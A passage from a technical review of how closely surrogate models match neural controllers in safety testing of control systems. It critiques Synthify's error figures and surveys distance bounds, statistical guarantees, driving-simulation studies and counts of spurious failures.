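| 0.04 | −0.06 to 0.14 | there may be a missed failure |
| 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 | the controller is safe from this start |

A distance bound also rules out missed failures wherever the surrogate passes by more than D, which Synthify's reruns of violations cannot do. If D is 0.1, the tester needs to run the controller only for starts where the surrogate's margin is between −0.1 and 0.1.

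For this to work, D has to be small compared with the limits in the specification. If x must stay within 0.5 of zero, no run can have a robustness value above 0.5, so we could never confirm that a run is safe if D were 0.5 or more. With b = 1, keeping D below 0.5 requires a maximum error below 0.25 if λ is 0.5, and below 0.005 if λ is 0.99.

The units matter too. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) uses a common definition of robustness in which the margin of a limit is the difference between its two sides. For the limit 3x < 1, the margin 1 − 3x changes three times as fast as x, so the robustness values can differ by 3D. The self-driving car's specification limits one variable in degrees and another in metres, so a tester needs a separate distance bound for each.

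Robustness values can also understate how much a run must change to alter its verdict. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that is always 0 and must, at every moment, be between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal would have to move by 2 to violate this specification, but its robustness value is 1. A tester who relies on the value may rerun the controller unnecessarily but will not reach a wrong verdict. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the value is exact for runs that satisfy a specification built only from "always" and "and", such as the car's specification.

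D compares states at the same moment, so it is sensitive to small delays. Suppose an error by the controller pushes x from 0 to 1.0 at step 5, and the surrogate makes the same error at step 6. Both runs break the limit of 0.5 and have a robustness value of −0.5. But they are 1.0 apart at step 5, so D is 1.0 and the surrogate's violation counts as possibly spurious. The Skorokhod distance, which allows for shifts in timing, would instead measure a shift of one step and no difference in value.

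Allowing such shifts weakens conclusions about deadlines. Suppose a signal that drops below −10 must rise above 10 within 2 seconds, and each event may shift by up to 0.1 seconds. If the surrogate meets this deadline, we can conclude only that the signal rises within 2.2 seconds under the controller. A limit that applies throughout a run is less sensitive, since a shift matters only if it moves a violation past the end of the run. *Robust satisfaction of temporal logic over real-valued signals* (2010) introduces robustness measures for time as well as for values, which can show how large a shift a run tolerates.

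### Guaranteeing a maximum error

All these calculations require an upper limit on the surrogate's error in every relevant state, and testing a sample of states doesn't provide one. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, solve the problem by designing the original controller to tolerate errors. That controller is a model predictive controller (MPC), not a neural network. At each step, it predicts the plant's behaviour some way ahead, searches for the best sequence of control signals that respects the limits, and applies only the first signal. The search is slow, so they train a neural network as the surrogate.

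They treat the surrogate's output as the MPC's output plus a disturbance, and design the MPC to keep the plant stable and within its limits as long as the disturbance never exceeds a chosen size, η. To leave room for errors, the MPC plans with stricter limits than the plant's real limits. The margin between them grows with each prediction step by the same kind of geometric sum as in the distance bound. With the numbers they report for a simulated chemical reactor, the margin starts at 0.2% of the state limits and reaches about 27% after 180 steps.

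For the reactor, η is 0.0051 and the coolant flow can range from 0 to 2, so the surrogate's maximum error must stay below about 0.26% of the range. Synthify's programs have an average error of 19% on their scale. The plants are different, but the gap shows how much stricter this kind of guarantee is than an acceptable-looking MAE. An earlier robust design would have required an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which Hertneck and colleagues consider impossible to achieve by learning.

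The error is checked by starting the surrogate from random states and letting it control the plant. A run passes only if the error stays within η at every state of the run. This tests the maximum error over the states the surrogate itself reaches, as the distance bound requires. Runs from independently chosen starting states are also statistically independent, unlike states from the same run.

They then use Hoeffding's inequality to get from the share of passing runs, μ̃, to the true probability of passing, μ:

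P(|μ̃ − μ| ≥ h) ≤ 2 exp(−2ph²)

Here p is the number of runs and h is the size of the sampling error. In their test, 99.87% of 34,980 runs passed. At 99% confidence, h is about 0.0087, so at least 99% of all starts lead to passing runs. The roughly 45 runs that failed were not necessarily unsafe, because the test condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative. If every run had passed, 459 runs would have been enough for the same claim, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is below 0.01.

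The surrogate took 3 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.71 seconds for the MPC. But the whole procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core computer, and the training set contained 1.6 million solved examples on a grid over just two state variables. The full grid has about 1,600 points along each axis, so a grid over four variables with the same spacing would need more than six trillion points. Later research tries to make such guarantees easier to obtain. *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees* (2023) aims to automate the approximation, and *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) aims to do without examples from the original controller.

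A tester can't redesign an existing neural controller to tolerate errors, but may be able to compute the maximum error exactly. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) compares a fast candidate controller with a slow baseline known to be stable. It gives conditions on the worst-case difference between the two that are sufficient for the candidate to be stable as well, and checks these conditions with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

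This works for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. A 0-or-1 variable for each unit records whether it is on or off. Once all these variables are fixed, the network is a linear formula. A linear surrogate or a decision tree can be included in the same problem. The solver searches for the combination with the largest difference and can rule out many combinations at once. In the worst case, though, the work doubles with each added unit, and 100 units have about 10³⁰ on-off patterns.

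Because the calculation covers every state in a chosen region, the tester doesn't have to guess which states the surrogate will visit. If the controller's runs stay more than bε/(1 − λ) inside the region's edge, the surrogate's runs can't leave the region. But the calculation also counts a large error in a part of the region that no run ever reaches. Schwan and colleagues also assume a stable baseline, whereas the stability of a neural controller is often in doubt. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) addresses the stability of such controllers directly.

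### Bounds that hold with a stated probability

When a worst-case bound is out of reach, conformal inference offers a cheaper one that holds for most runs. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, use it for surrogates that predict the behaviour of a whole system, but the method works for any error that one can compute for each run. The tester draws m random starts and records the largest distance between the surrogate's and the controller's runs from each one. To get a bound that holds with a probability of 1 − α, the tester sorts the m distances and takes the one in position

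⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 starts and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest distance. A new run from the same distribution of starts will stay within it with a probability of at least 95%. The method needs no λ and makes no assumption about the shape of the errors.

Bounding only the largest distance in each run requires far fewer runs than bounding every variable separately at every step. With a 5% risk of failure, a single bound on the largest distance requires at least 19 runs. Separate bounds for two variables over 200 steps would split that risk 400 ways, so each could fail with a probability of only 0.0125%, which requires at least 7,999 runs. Before taking the maximum, Hashemi and colleagues weight the errors so that one variable with large values doesn't dominate. They also found that training surrogates on mean squared error can leave a few very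 large errors, which make the bound wide, so they minimise a chosen quantile of the errors instead.

Fan and colleagues apply conformal inference directly to robustness values. They train a model to predict the value from the starting conditions and other parameters, without simulating the run, and calculate an interval around the prediction. If the whole interval for a region of parameters is above zero, they classify the region as safe at the chosen probability. If the interval includes zero, they split the region and try again. A poor model makes the interval wider but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

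A tester can run the controller and its surrogate from each of 99 random starts, compute the robustness value for both, and take the 95th smallest difference between the two values. If that difference is 0.1, the values will differ by at most 0.1 for at least 95% of new random starts, on average over repetitions of the whole procedure. This measures the difference in robustness directly, instead of deriving a distance from the output error and then a robustness difference from that distance.

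But the guarantee covers starts drawn at random, and a falsification search looks for unusual ones. Hashemi and colleagues show how to adjust the bound when the distribution changes by a limited amount. One measure of the change is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. If total variation can be up to 0.03, a 95% guarantee requires roughly the 98th percentile of recorded errors instead of the 95th. If it can be 0.05 or more, no finite bound is available at that level. A search that concentrates on a small set of dangerous starts can produce a total variation close to 1.

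Rare failures cause a related problem even without a search. If the controller fails from 1% of random starts, all of those starts could belong to the 5% for which the bound doesn't hold. The surrogate could then pass comfortably from all of them without violating the 95% guarantee. To rule this out, the tester would need an α well below the failure rate, which would require at least several hundred runs of the slow controller.

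## Experiments that compare output error with closed-loop behaviour

Calculating how far a surrogate's errors can move the plant requires knowing how strongly the controller corrects disturbances, which is often unknown for a neural controller. Experiments can show more directly how output error relates to closed-loop behaviour. Researchers measure each model's output error on recorded states, let each model control the plant, and check whether the models with the smallest errors also control it best.

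Many of these experiments come from research on self-driving cars, where the model usually imitates a human driver or a scripted program rather than a neural controller, so the results carry over only partly. A human may steer differently in two situations that look the same on camera, which makes some of the model's error unavoidable, whereas most neural controllers give the same output for the same input. The experiments also measure how well the car drives, not whether it fails in the same situations as the original driver. If that driver never crashes, a crash by the model counts as a spurious failure, but there are no missed failures to find.

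### Steering error and driving success

In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The networks imitated a scripted program that had access to the exact map and the positions of all vehicles and pedestrians, but they received only camera images, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left at the next intersection". The networks differed in depth, training method and amount of training data, which ranged from 0.2 to 80 hours of driving.

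To measure closed-loop performance, Codevilla and colleagues had each network steer through 25 trips among moving traffic and counted the share it completed. They repeated the test at several stages of training. They then correlated this success rate with the steering error on recorded driving, using a town and weather that the networks had not seen in training:

| Error on recorded driving | Correlation with success rate (without sign) |
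|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.39 |
| Absolute error | 0.61 |
| Absolute error weighted by speed | no improvement |
| Speed-weighted error added up over several steps | no improvement |
| Quantised classification error | 0.65 |
| Thresholded relative error | 0.64 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in success that a straight-line fit explains. This share is 15% for squared error and 42% for the best measure in the table, so even the best measure leaves more than half the variation unexplained.

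Squared error did worst even though it gives the most weight to large mistakes, which one would expect to cause crashes. This may be because a few frames dominate it. A network that starts a sharp turn slightly early makes a large error for a moment, but may still get round the corner. The comparison between measures is also slightly uneven, because Codevilla and colleagues dropped the worst half of the networks on each plot's own error measure, so different measures may have kept different networks. Dropping these networks also narrows the range of errors, which tends to lower a correlation.

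The choice of recorded states mattered more than the choice of formula. The squared error's correlation of 0.39 is for images from a forward-facing camera while the scripted program drove normally. When the recordings included random steering disturbances from which the program had to recover, the correlation rose to 0.54. With two additional cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right, it reached 0.77. The extra images show the road roughly as it would look from a car that has drifted off course. Tests that compare a surrogate with its controller should include such states too.

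The result can depend on where the car drives, even with the same networks and error measure. Codevilla and colleagues list four networks that differ only in regularisation, the techniques used to stop a network from memorising its training data. One such technique, dropout, randomly switches off units during training. The table gives the number of successful trips out of 25.

| Regularisation | Squared error, familiar town | Trips completed | Squared error, new town | Trips completed |
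|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0014 | 23 | 0.0092 | 2 |
| Mild dropout | 0.0010 | 21 | 0.0074 | 5 |
| High dropout | 0.0007 | 19 | 0.0166 | 1 |
| High dropout, altered images | 0.0013 | 22 | 0.0051 | 9 |

In the new town, networks with lower squared error completed more trips. In the familiar town the order was reversed, though this may be partly chance, because 23 and 19 trips out of 25 are not far apart. But a researcher who had tested only in the familiar town and picked the network with the smallest error would have chosen the one that completed the fewest trips in both towns.

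Codevilla and colleagues tested whether the option with the smallest error also drove best, for six design decisions in each of two towns. The option with the smallest squared error drove best in 6 of the 12 cases, and the option with the smallest thresholded relative error did so in 10. Each decision had only two to four options, so random picks would have been right in four or five cases.

Two networks in the same study had similar errors on recorded driving, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. In plots over time, both networks' outputs often deviated from the scripted program's. One visible difference was that the crashing network made a single large error in a turn, which had little effect on its average error.

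Closed-loop measures don't always correlate strongly with each other either. The distance driven between infractions, such as collisions or driving on the pavement, had a correlation of 0.77 with success rate but only 0.44 with the average share of the route covered. A car can get most of the way to its destination while committing many infractions. Codevilla and colleagues therefore recommend measuring several aspects of driving.

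### Small errors and lane departures

Ul Haq and colleagues compared offline and online tests scenario by scenario. Their first study used two publicly available networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, which others had trained on video of a human driver. A commercial simulator generated 50 random scenarios with different roads, weather and traffic. In the offline test, they compared each network's outputs with the steering angles the simulator calculated from the shape of the road. In the online test, the network drove the simulated car.

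The offline result counted as acceptable if the MAE was below 0.1, which corresponds to 2.5° of steering. The online result counted as acceptable if the car stayed within about one metre of its lane's centre. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 scenarios and a third network, Komanda.

| Study and network | Small error, stayed in limit | Small error, left limit | Large error, stayed in limit | Large error, left limit | Tests disagree |
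|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, Autumn | 4 | 22 | 0 | 24 | 44% |
| First study, Chauffeur | 9 | 17 | 0 | 24 | 34% |
| 2021, Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 46% |
| 2021, Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63% |
| 2021, Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60% |

In almost every disagreement, the offline test passed a network that then steered the car too far from the centre of its lane. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1° in every image, but the car drifted more than 1.5 metres when the network was in control. In the tables of Ul Haq and colleagues, large errors led to violations in all but two cases, both just over the error limit and just under the distance limit. They attribute these exceptions to short roads that ended before the car had drifted far enough, and conclude that large errors always led to violations.

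This conclusion is less impressive because the cars exceeded the limit in most runs anyway. In the 2021 study, they did so in 224 of 270 runs (83%), including 74 of the 76 runs with a large offline error (97%) and 150 of the 194 with a small one (77%). A violation was therefore only six percentage points less likely in runs with a small offline error than in all runs, and the offline test missed two thirds of the violations.

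Part of the disagreement may come from the error limit itself. Ul Haq and colleagues chose 2.5° to match a departure of one metre. They assumed a speed of 30 km/h and a duration of 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of how long a driver takes to react and brake. In that time the car covers 22.5 metres, and a straight line at 2.5° to the lane ends about one metre to the side. But a steering error keeps turning the car for as long as it lasts, so the car follows a curve. In a simple vehicle model,

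sideways movement ≈ (distance travelled)² × tan(steering error) / (2 × wheelbase)

where the wheelbase is the distance between the front and rear axles. If the wheelbase is 2.9 metres and the front wheels are 2.5° off throughout, the car moves about 3.8 metres sideways. An error of about 0.7° is enough for one metre. The calculation assumes that the error always has the same sign and that the network doesn't correct the drift. If it is roughly right, the offline limit was too lenient.

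Ul Haq and colleagues write that lowering the limit to 0.05 changes the counts but not their conclusions. They also found that the rank correlation between MAE and distance from the centre of the lane, which doesn't depend on any limit, was below 0.5 for all three networks.

In their 2021 study, Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which the faster offline test would be enough. They ran more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours of simulation, and used a rule-learning algorithm to relate the results to features such as road type and weather. No rule predicted agreement between the tests with more than 71% accuracy. The best rule predicted disagreement for Autumn on curved roads, where the two tests had different results about 95% of the time. The rules also differed between networks, so a tester couldn't learn them on one model and apply them to another.

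### Synthify's claim that an error of 0.19 is acceptable

Shi and colleagues call Synthify's average normalised MAE of 0.19 small and acceptable, citing the two studies by Ul Haq and colleagues, but it is nearly four times the limit in those studies. That limit is an MAE of 0.1 on steering outputs that run from −1 to 1, which corresponds to 0.05 on Synthify's scale from 0 to 1. On the cited studies' steering scale, which spans 50°, Synthify's average error would be 9.5°.

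None of Synthify's eight programs meets the converted limit. The self-driving program comes closest, with an error of 0.07, and the Oscillator's error of 0.40 is eight times the limit. Even under the unconverted limit of 0.1, only the self-driving program is clearly below it, and the Quadcopter's program, at 0.10, is borderline.

Neither of the cited studies compares a surrogate's outputs with those of a neural controller, although Shi and colleagues describe them as evaluating how closely the outputs of real systems and their proxies match. The closest comparison is a preliminary experiment in which Ul Haq and colleagues tested whether simulated images can replace real ones, so the proxy is a set of images. They paired each simulated drive with a stretch of real driving whose steering angles differed by at most 0.1 on average. They then gave both sets of images to the same network and called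 the results consistent if its two MAEs differed by at most 0.1. On average, the MAEs differed by 0.03 for Autumn and 0.08 for Chauffeur. In the main experiment, 0.1 is the limit for the difference between a network's output and the correct steering angle.

Their results also give little support for accepting an average error of 0.19. In the 2021 study, 74 of the 76 runs with an MAE of 0.1 or more ended in a violation, and so did most of the runs with an MAE below 0.1. If these results carried over to Synthify, they would suggest that its programs behave quite differently in closed loop than the controllers do.

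These results may not carry over to Synthify's programs. Ul Haq and colleagues derived their limit for a car at a particular speed, and the limit for a pendulum may be higher or lower. Their networks also had to match correct steering, so a large error meant bad driving. A program that differs from its controller by 0.19 may still keep the plant safe, or fail in the same cases as the controller. The cited studies therefore don't show that Synthify's programs are bad surrogates, but they don't show that the error is acceptable either. Showing that would require tests with the programs in the loop.

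### Errors in the car's path

One can calculate where steering errors would take a car without running a full simulation. *Addressing the Waypoint–Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (Rodríguez-Vidal, Villalonga and colleagues, 2026) does this with simple models of a car's motion. One of them treats the car as a bicycle with a position, a heading and a speed. At each step, throttle and brake change the speed, steering changes the heading, and the speed and heading determine the next position. The predicted and recorded actions each give a path from the same starting state, and the error is the average distance between corresponding points.

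For example, suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second with a wheelbase of 2.9 metres, and a model's steering is always off by 1°. After four seconds, the car is about 4.8 metres off to the side if the error keeps the same sign, but only about 0.6 metres off if the sign changes every half second. The steering MAE is 1° in both cases, but the path error differs because it also depends on the sign and order of the steering errors.

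Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues correlated different kinds of error with the share of trips completed by versions of CIL++, a network that outputs throttle, steering and brake commands. They trained the networks on two sets of CARLA recordings, one from a small town with single-lane roads and one from several towns with motorways and multi-lane traffic. Overall, path errors correlated more strongly with success than errors in the raw actions did. The advantage was smaller over errors in steering alone, which Codevilla and colleagues had used, and path errors did about as well or better. All the correlations were weaker for the more complex traffic.

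The recordings are named after Roach, a driving network trained by reinforcement learning. If Roach did the driving, the original was a neural controller, which makes this experiment closer to the surrogate case than experiments where the original was a human driver or a scripted program.

The result seems to conflict with that of Codevilla and colleagues, who found no benefit from adding up speed-weighted steering errors over time. They meant this sum to roughly measure how far the car strays from its path, but it adds up the errors only once. A change in position requires adding them up twice, because a steering error changes the car's heading, which then moves the car sideways. The vehicle models do both steps and also include speed, which may explain the difference, though the two experiments also used different networks and recordings.

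Training experiments give further evidence that path errors are more relevant than action errors. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues trained CIL++ and another network, MILE, to minimise path error instead of action error, and tested them on ten difficult CARLA routes. With the better vehicle model for each network, the driving score, which combines progress with penalties for infractions, rose from 43.6 to 66.9 for CIL++ and from 51.7 to 67.7 for MILE. When originally trained on actions, the networks had completed only 52% and 57% of their routes on average.

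But a path can also score well on a recording and work badly in traffic. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues tested three ways of turning the networks' outputs into paths: a small neural network that learns the conversion from data, the bicycle model, and a model that makes the path's curvature change gradually. They scored the paths on two benchmarks built from recordings of real traffic. In navtest, the scene unfolds the same way whatever the car does, while in navhard the car's plan affects what happens next.

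| Network and conversion | navtest (fixed scene) | navhard (reactive scene) |
|---|---|---|
| CIL++, learned conversion | 84.5 | 21.0 |
| CIL++, bicycle model | 83.3 | 27.3 |
| CIL++, gradual curvature | 82.5 | 27.3 |
| MILE, learned conversion | 83.5 | 24.2 |
| MILE, bicycle model | 82.7 | 28.2 |
| MILE, gradual curvature | 82.8 | 29.5 |

For both networks, the learned conversion has the highest score in the fixed scenes and the lowest in the reactive ones. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up once the car's movements affect the scene. A flexible network can fit the fixed recordings slightly better, while the vehicle models allow only paths that a car could plausibly drive. The two benchmarks also use different scoring formulas, so the feedback may not be the only reason for the reversal.

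For surrogates, the same approach would pass the controller's and the surrogate's outputs through a simple model of the plant for a few steps and compare the resulting states. This takes less computation than a full simulation but still needs the controller's outputs. The result also depends on the length of the paths, since the constant and the alternating steering errors would look much the same over one or two steps.

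### Surrogates in control of the plant

The most direct test is to run the plant with the surrogate in place of the original controller and observe how it behaves. Salehi and Pattabiraman did this with their networks that replace conventional vehicle software after a cyberattack, whereas in Synthify a program stands in for a network. They tested the networks on four simulated and three real vehicles and measured how far each vehicle ended up from its intended destination, counting more than 10 metres as a failure.

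Without an attack, the average deviation was 5.4 ± 2.2 metres. Under attack, it was 7.8 metres over five missions, all of which succeeded. Salehi and Pattabiraman compared this with Gecko, an earlier method that replaces the damaged part with one that returns a default value. Gecko's average deviation was 48.2 metres.

Comparing the networks with Gecko is the closed-loop equivalent of comparing a surrogate's MAE with that of a constant output. It shows that the networks' responses to changing conditions made a large difference to where the vehicles ended up. The networks' average R² of 0.96 doesn't indicate whether the remaining error moves the vehicle by one metre or by fifty. The deviation in metres does, and it also shows the margin left before a mission fails, which under attack is little more than two metres on average.

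*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a master's seminar project from 2026, builds a surrogate in the strict sense, starting from a neural controller that balances a pole on a cart by applying a force between −3 and 3. The students recorded the controller's outputs while adding random noise to its actions, so that the data included recoveries from near-failures. They then fitted a decision tree of at most seven levels to this data. Each path through the tree ends in a fixed output, so the tree can output at most 128 different forces.

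Both controllers appeared perfect by the usual standard. The network reached the maximum return of 1,000 in every evaluation run, and the tree kept the pole up for 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs. On the same recorded states, the tree's outputs also followed the network's closely, except where the tree jumped between its fixed output values.

In separate runs, however, the network and the tree moved the plant differently. The network held the pole almost still with small, smooth corrections. The tree switched rapidly between pushing left and right, and the pole swung back and forth between two angles. Near the upright position, the network can reduce its force gradually, while the tree has to jump from one fixed force to another. On a real machine, this switching would cause wear.

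A tree that constantly shakes the cart could also change the verdict of a safety test. Synthify's specification for CartPole limits the velocities as well as the pole's angle, so the tree might exceed a velocity limit that the network stays within. This would be a spurious failure, despite the tree's perfect success rate. The size of the swings is unclear. The project puts them at about ±0.5 radians but also states that a run fails beyond ±0.209, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

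Fifty successful runs also don't rule out rare failures. If the runs are independent, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. When failures do occur, an average over many runs can hide them. Cyranka and colleagues reported in 2023 that simplified controllers with a high average return had more persistent bad solutions, meaning runs that get stuck in poor behaviour. If 2% of starting states led to a return of 0 and all others to 1,000, the average would still be 980. A falsification search would look for the starting states that fail.

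## Counting spurious failures as an indirect check

A falsification search that uses the surrogate can find spurious failures, meaning the surrogate fails but the real controller does not when the tester runs it from the same starting conditions. The number of spurious failures indicates how well the surrogate matches the controller. Counting them takes almost no extra computation, because the tester has to confirm each failure on the real controller anyway. In Synthify, running the neural controller during the search took only 5.0 of the 97.0 seconds that 50 search attempts needed on average.

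Some software-testing papers use "spurious failure" in a different sense. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) use it for failures that result from invalid test inputs, such as commanding an autopilot to climb while the aircraft's nose points down.

A safety tester wants to know whether the system fails from the same starting points with either model in the loop, and replaying failures comes close to measuring this. The result includes the effects of feedback and the order of the errors, and the tester doesn't have to choose a scale or a tolerance. In the earlier comparison of three surrogates with the same MAE, for example, a count of spurious failures would identify the one with spikes.

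A replay isolates the surrogate's influence only if everything else stays the same. If the simulation includes random wind or sensor noise, a violation may disappear just because the wind or noise was more favorable in the second run. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) avoids this by restricting its method to deterministic systems. With a random simulation, the tester can use the same random numbers in both runs.

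The tester also has to decide what counts as the same failure. Shi and colleagues call a violation spurious if the replay reveals no violation at all. The car might drift more than 2 metres to the left at step 50 under Synthify's program, but turn more than 90° from the road's direction at step 150 under the neural controller. They would count this failure as genuine. Their definition suits a tester looking for any failure of the controller, but it is a lenient test of fidelity. Recording which limit each run broke, and when, would be stricter.

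### Synthify's counts beside its output errors

To count spurious failures, Shi and colleagues ran 50 trials on each of their eight systems. Each trial is a search that starts from a random input and tries up to 100 variations of it. They repeated the experiment ten times and averaged the results. The last column of the table gives the share of trials in which PSY-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool, found a failure in a separate experiment that ran the real controller throughout.

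| System | Normalised MAE | Spurious failures in 50 trials | PSY-TaLiRo's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Driving | 0.07 | 3.5 | 96.2% |
| Quadcopter | 0.10 | 6.3 | 99.0% |
| 4-Car Platoon | 0.11 | 0 | 42.0% |
| Pendulum | 0.14 | 4.4 | 0% |
| 8-Car Platoon | 0.18 | 0 | 0% |
| Lane Keeping | 0.22 | 1.0 | 0% |
| CartPole | 0.31 | 1.6 | 99.8% |
| Oscillator | 0.40 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Mean | 0.19 | 2.1 | 54.5% |

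Shi and colleagues take both the errors and the spurious failures as evidence that the programs match the controllers. They expect a program whose outputs are closer to the controller's to produce fewer spurious failures. If closeness were the main influence on the counts, the two columns would tend to rise together, but their rank correlation is about −0.5. The Oscillator has the largest error and no spurious failures, while the self-driving car has the smallest error and 3.5 spurious failures.

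Eight systems are too few to establish a negative trend, since a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about one time in five even if the columns were unrelated. But the table does not support the expected positive relation either. Although both averages may be low enough to be encouraging, nobody could have predicted from the errors alone which programs would produce spurious failures, so the MAE column and the counts do not corroborate each other. The errors are also harder to compare between systems because it is unclear how Shi and colleagues scaled the outputs.

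A smaller error may still lead to fewer spurious failures within a single system. One could test this by fitting several programs of different quality to the same controller and running the same search on each. If Shi and colleagues fitted a new program in each of their ten repeats, they already have some of the necessary data but report only averages.

The counts are easier to judge as a share of all the violations the search found. In the main experiment, all of Synthify's trials ended with a genuine failure. If the same was true when Shi and colleagues counted the spurious ones, the Quadcopter's search produced 50 genuine failures and 6.3 spurious ones, so about 11% were spurious. The share is 6.5% for the self-driving car and 4% for the average count of 2.1. On that assumption, a violation found with one of the programs is very likely to be genuine, though the programs' fidelity is only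 one possible reason.

### Systems that fail easily

Some systems fail under almost any controller, so even a poor surrogate produces few spurious failures. Suppose the real controller fails from 950 of 1,000 starts, and a surrogate that always outputs zero fails from all of them. Only 50 of the surrogate's 1,000 failures are spurious. If the search picks 50 of the 1,000 failures at random, it finds 2.5 spurious ones on average, close to Synthify's mean of 2.1, even though the surrogate ignores the state.

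The Oscillator may be such a system. PSY-TaLiRo found failures with the real controller in 99% of trials, but a trial can run the system about 100 times. Even if only 5% of starts led to a failure, 100 random starts would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one. We therefore can't tell from the success rate whether nearly every start fails or only one in twenty, and the answer greatly affects what zero spurious failures mean. Running the controller from a few dozen random starts would settle the question.

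Ease of failure can't explain all the counts, because PSY-TaLiRo was equally successful on the Quadcopter, which has the most spurious failures.

For the 8-Car Platoon, zero spurious failures are much better evidence of a match. PSY-TaLiRo found no failures in ten repeats of 50 trials, so the real controller probably fails from few starts. A program that failed from arbitrary starts would have produced mostly spurious failures. Since every failure found with the program also occurred with the controller, the program must fail mainly where the controller does. The comparison isn't perfect, because PSY-TaLiRo searched for violations of all 30 limits in the specification at once, while Synthify searched one limit at a time.

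Besides speeding up the search, the programs seem to lead it to failures that it would otherwise have missed. When Shi and colleagues ran Synthify's search with the neural controller in the loop throughout, only 51.7% of trials succeeded, compared with 100% with the programs. A surrogate that breaks the limits more readily than the controller could be especially useful for finding such failures, even if it is a less faithful copy.

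### The influence of the specification and the search

The same surrogate can produce no spurious failures under one specification and many under another, even though its MAE is the same. In the plant used earlier, the surrogate with a constant error of 0.05, and therefore an MAE of 0.05, pushes x towards 0.10. It never fails from a start between −0.4 and 0.4 if the limit is 0.5, but it fails from every permitted start if the limit is 0.09. All these failures are spurious, because the real controller halves x at each step and so keeps it within the limit.

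Kundu and colleagues provide a real example in the tests of their tool, FlexiFal. FlexiFal includes a neural network that imitates an entire system. The network stays the same after a spurious failure, so one can compare counts for the same surrogate. They report the largest number of spurious failures that the search discarded before it found a genuine one, over up to ten successful runs. They searched both with an adversarial attack, which follows the network's gradients towards a failure, and with a verifier, which analyses the network's behaviour over whole regions of inputs.

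| System and specification | Attack | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, first specification | 0 | 0 |
| Oscillator, third specification | 5 | 9 |
| Navigation, third specification | 0 | 3 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 3 | 1 |

For the oscillator (a different system from Synthify's), changing the specification raised the count of spurious failures from 0 to 5 with the same network and attack. For the navigation system, changing only the search raised it from 0 to 3. Neither search is consistently better at avoiding spurious failures, since the verifier needed fewer attempts for the cruise control. The counts are maximums, not averages, so a single unlucky run can determine them.

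A search that stops at the first violation tends to produce more spurious failures than one that looks for the worst violation. Synthify's search stops as soon as the robustness value is negative, even if it is only −0.001, so a tiny difference between the program and the controller can turn the failure into a pass. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* describes a search that minimizes the robustness value instead. In one of its examples, the search found a value of −2.13 on the surrogate, and the real system reached −2.014. This error of about 0.12 would have been enough to make a violation of −0.05 spurious, but here the real system still failed.

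In Synthify, the count also depends on the number of trials, but not proportionally, because each spurious failure triggers a change to the program. If nothing but the number of trials changed, 500 trials would produce about ten times as many spurious failures as 50.

### Refinement changes the surrogate

Because of this refinement, the Quadcopter's average of 6.3 spurious failures comes from about seven successive versions of the program. A low count can mean either that the original program was good or that the first adjustment repaired it.

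Suppose program A has one serious flaw that would cause spurious failures in 20 of 50 trials, and program B has five minor flaws that would each cause one. If a tester repairs each flaw after the first failure it causes, A produces one spurious failure and B produces five, although A was originally much worse. To compare the original programs, the tester would have to leave them unchanged during the count. Shi and colleagues don't say whether they measured the MAE before or after refinement, so the two columns may describe different versions of the programs.

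They tested how much refinement contributes by running Synthify without it. The share of successful trials fell from 100% to 87.5%. Coverage, the share of the specification's separate limits that the search broke, fell from 83.9% to 71.4%. The time fell only slightly, from 97.0 to 94.5 seconds.

A single system may account for the falls in both averages. There are eight systems, and a fall from 100% to 87.5% is exactly one eighth. Coverage also fell by 12.5 percentage points. Both falls would result if the search found no genuine failures on one system where it had previously broken every limit, and did as well as before on the other seven. The main results show full coverage for the Quadcopter, the self-driving car and the Oscillator. The Oscillator's program produced no spurious failures and so never needed refinement, which leaves the Quadcopter and the self-driving car as the likely candidates.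 These two also have the smallest output errors. But several smaller declines could produce the same averages, and Shi and colleagues don't report the results for each system.

If one system was responsible, its original program had one of the smallest errors but was useless for finding failures until it was refined. That refinement took few spurious failures, so the average of 2.1 would not reveal the problem.

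Synthify doesn't look for missed failures, so refinement can't correct them. An adjustment might even make the program pass from nearby starting states where the controller fails. The improved coverage in the experiment suggests that this was not a serious problem overall, but counting spurious failures can't detect it.

### Missed failures, precision and recall

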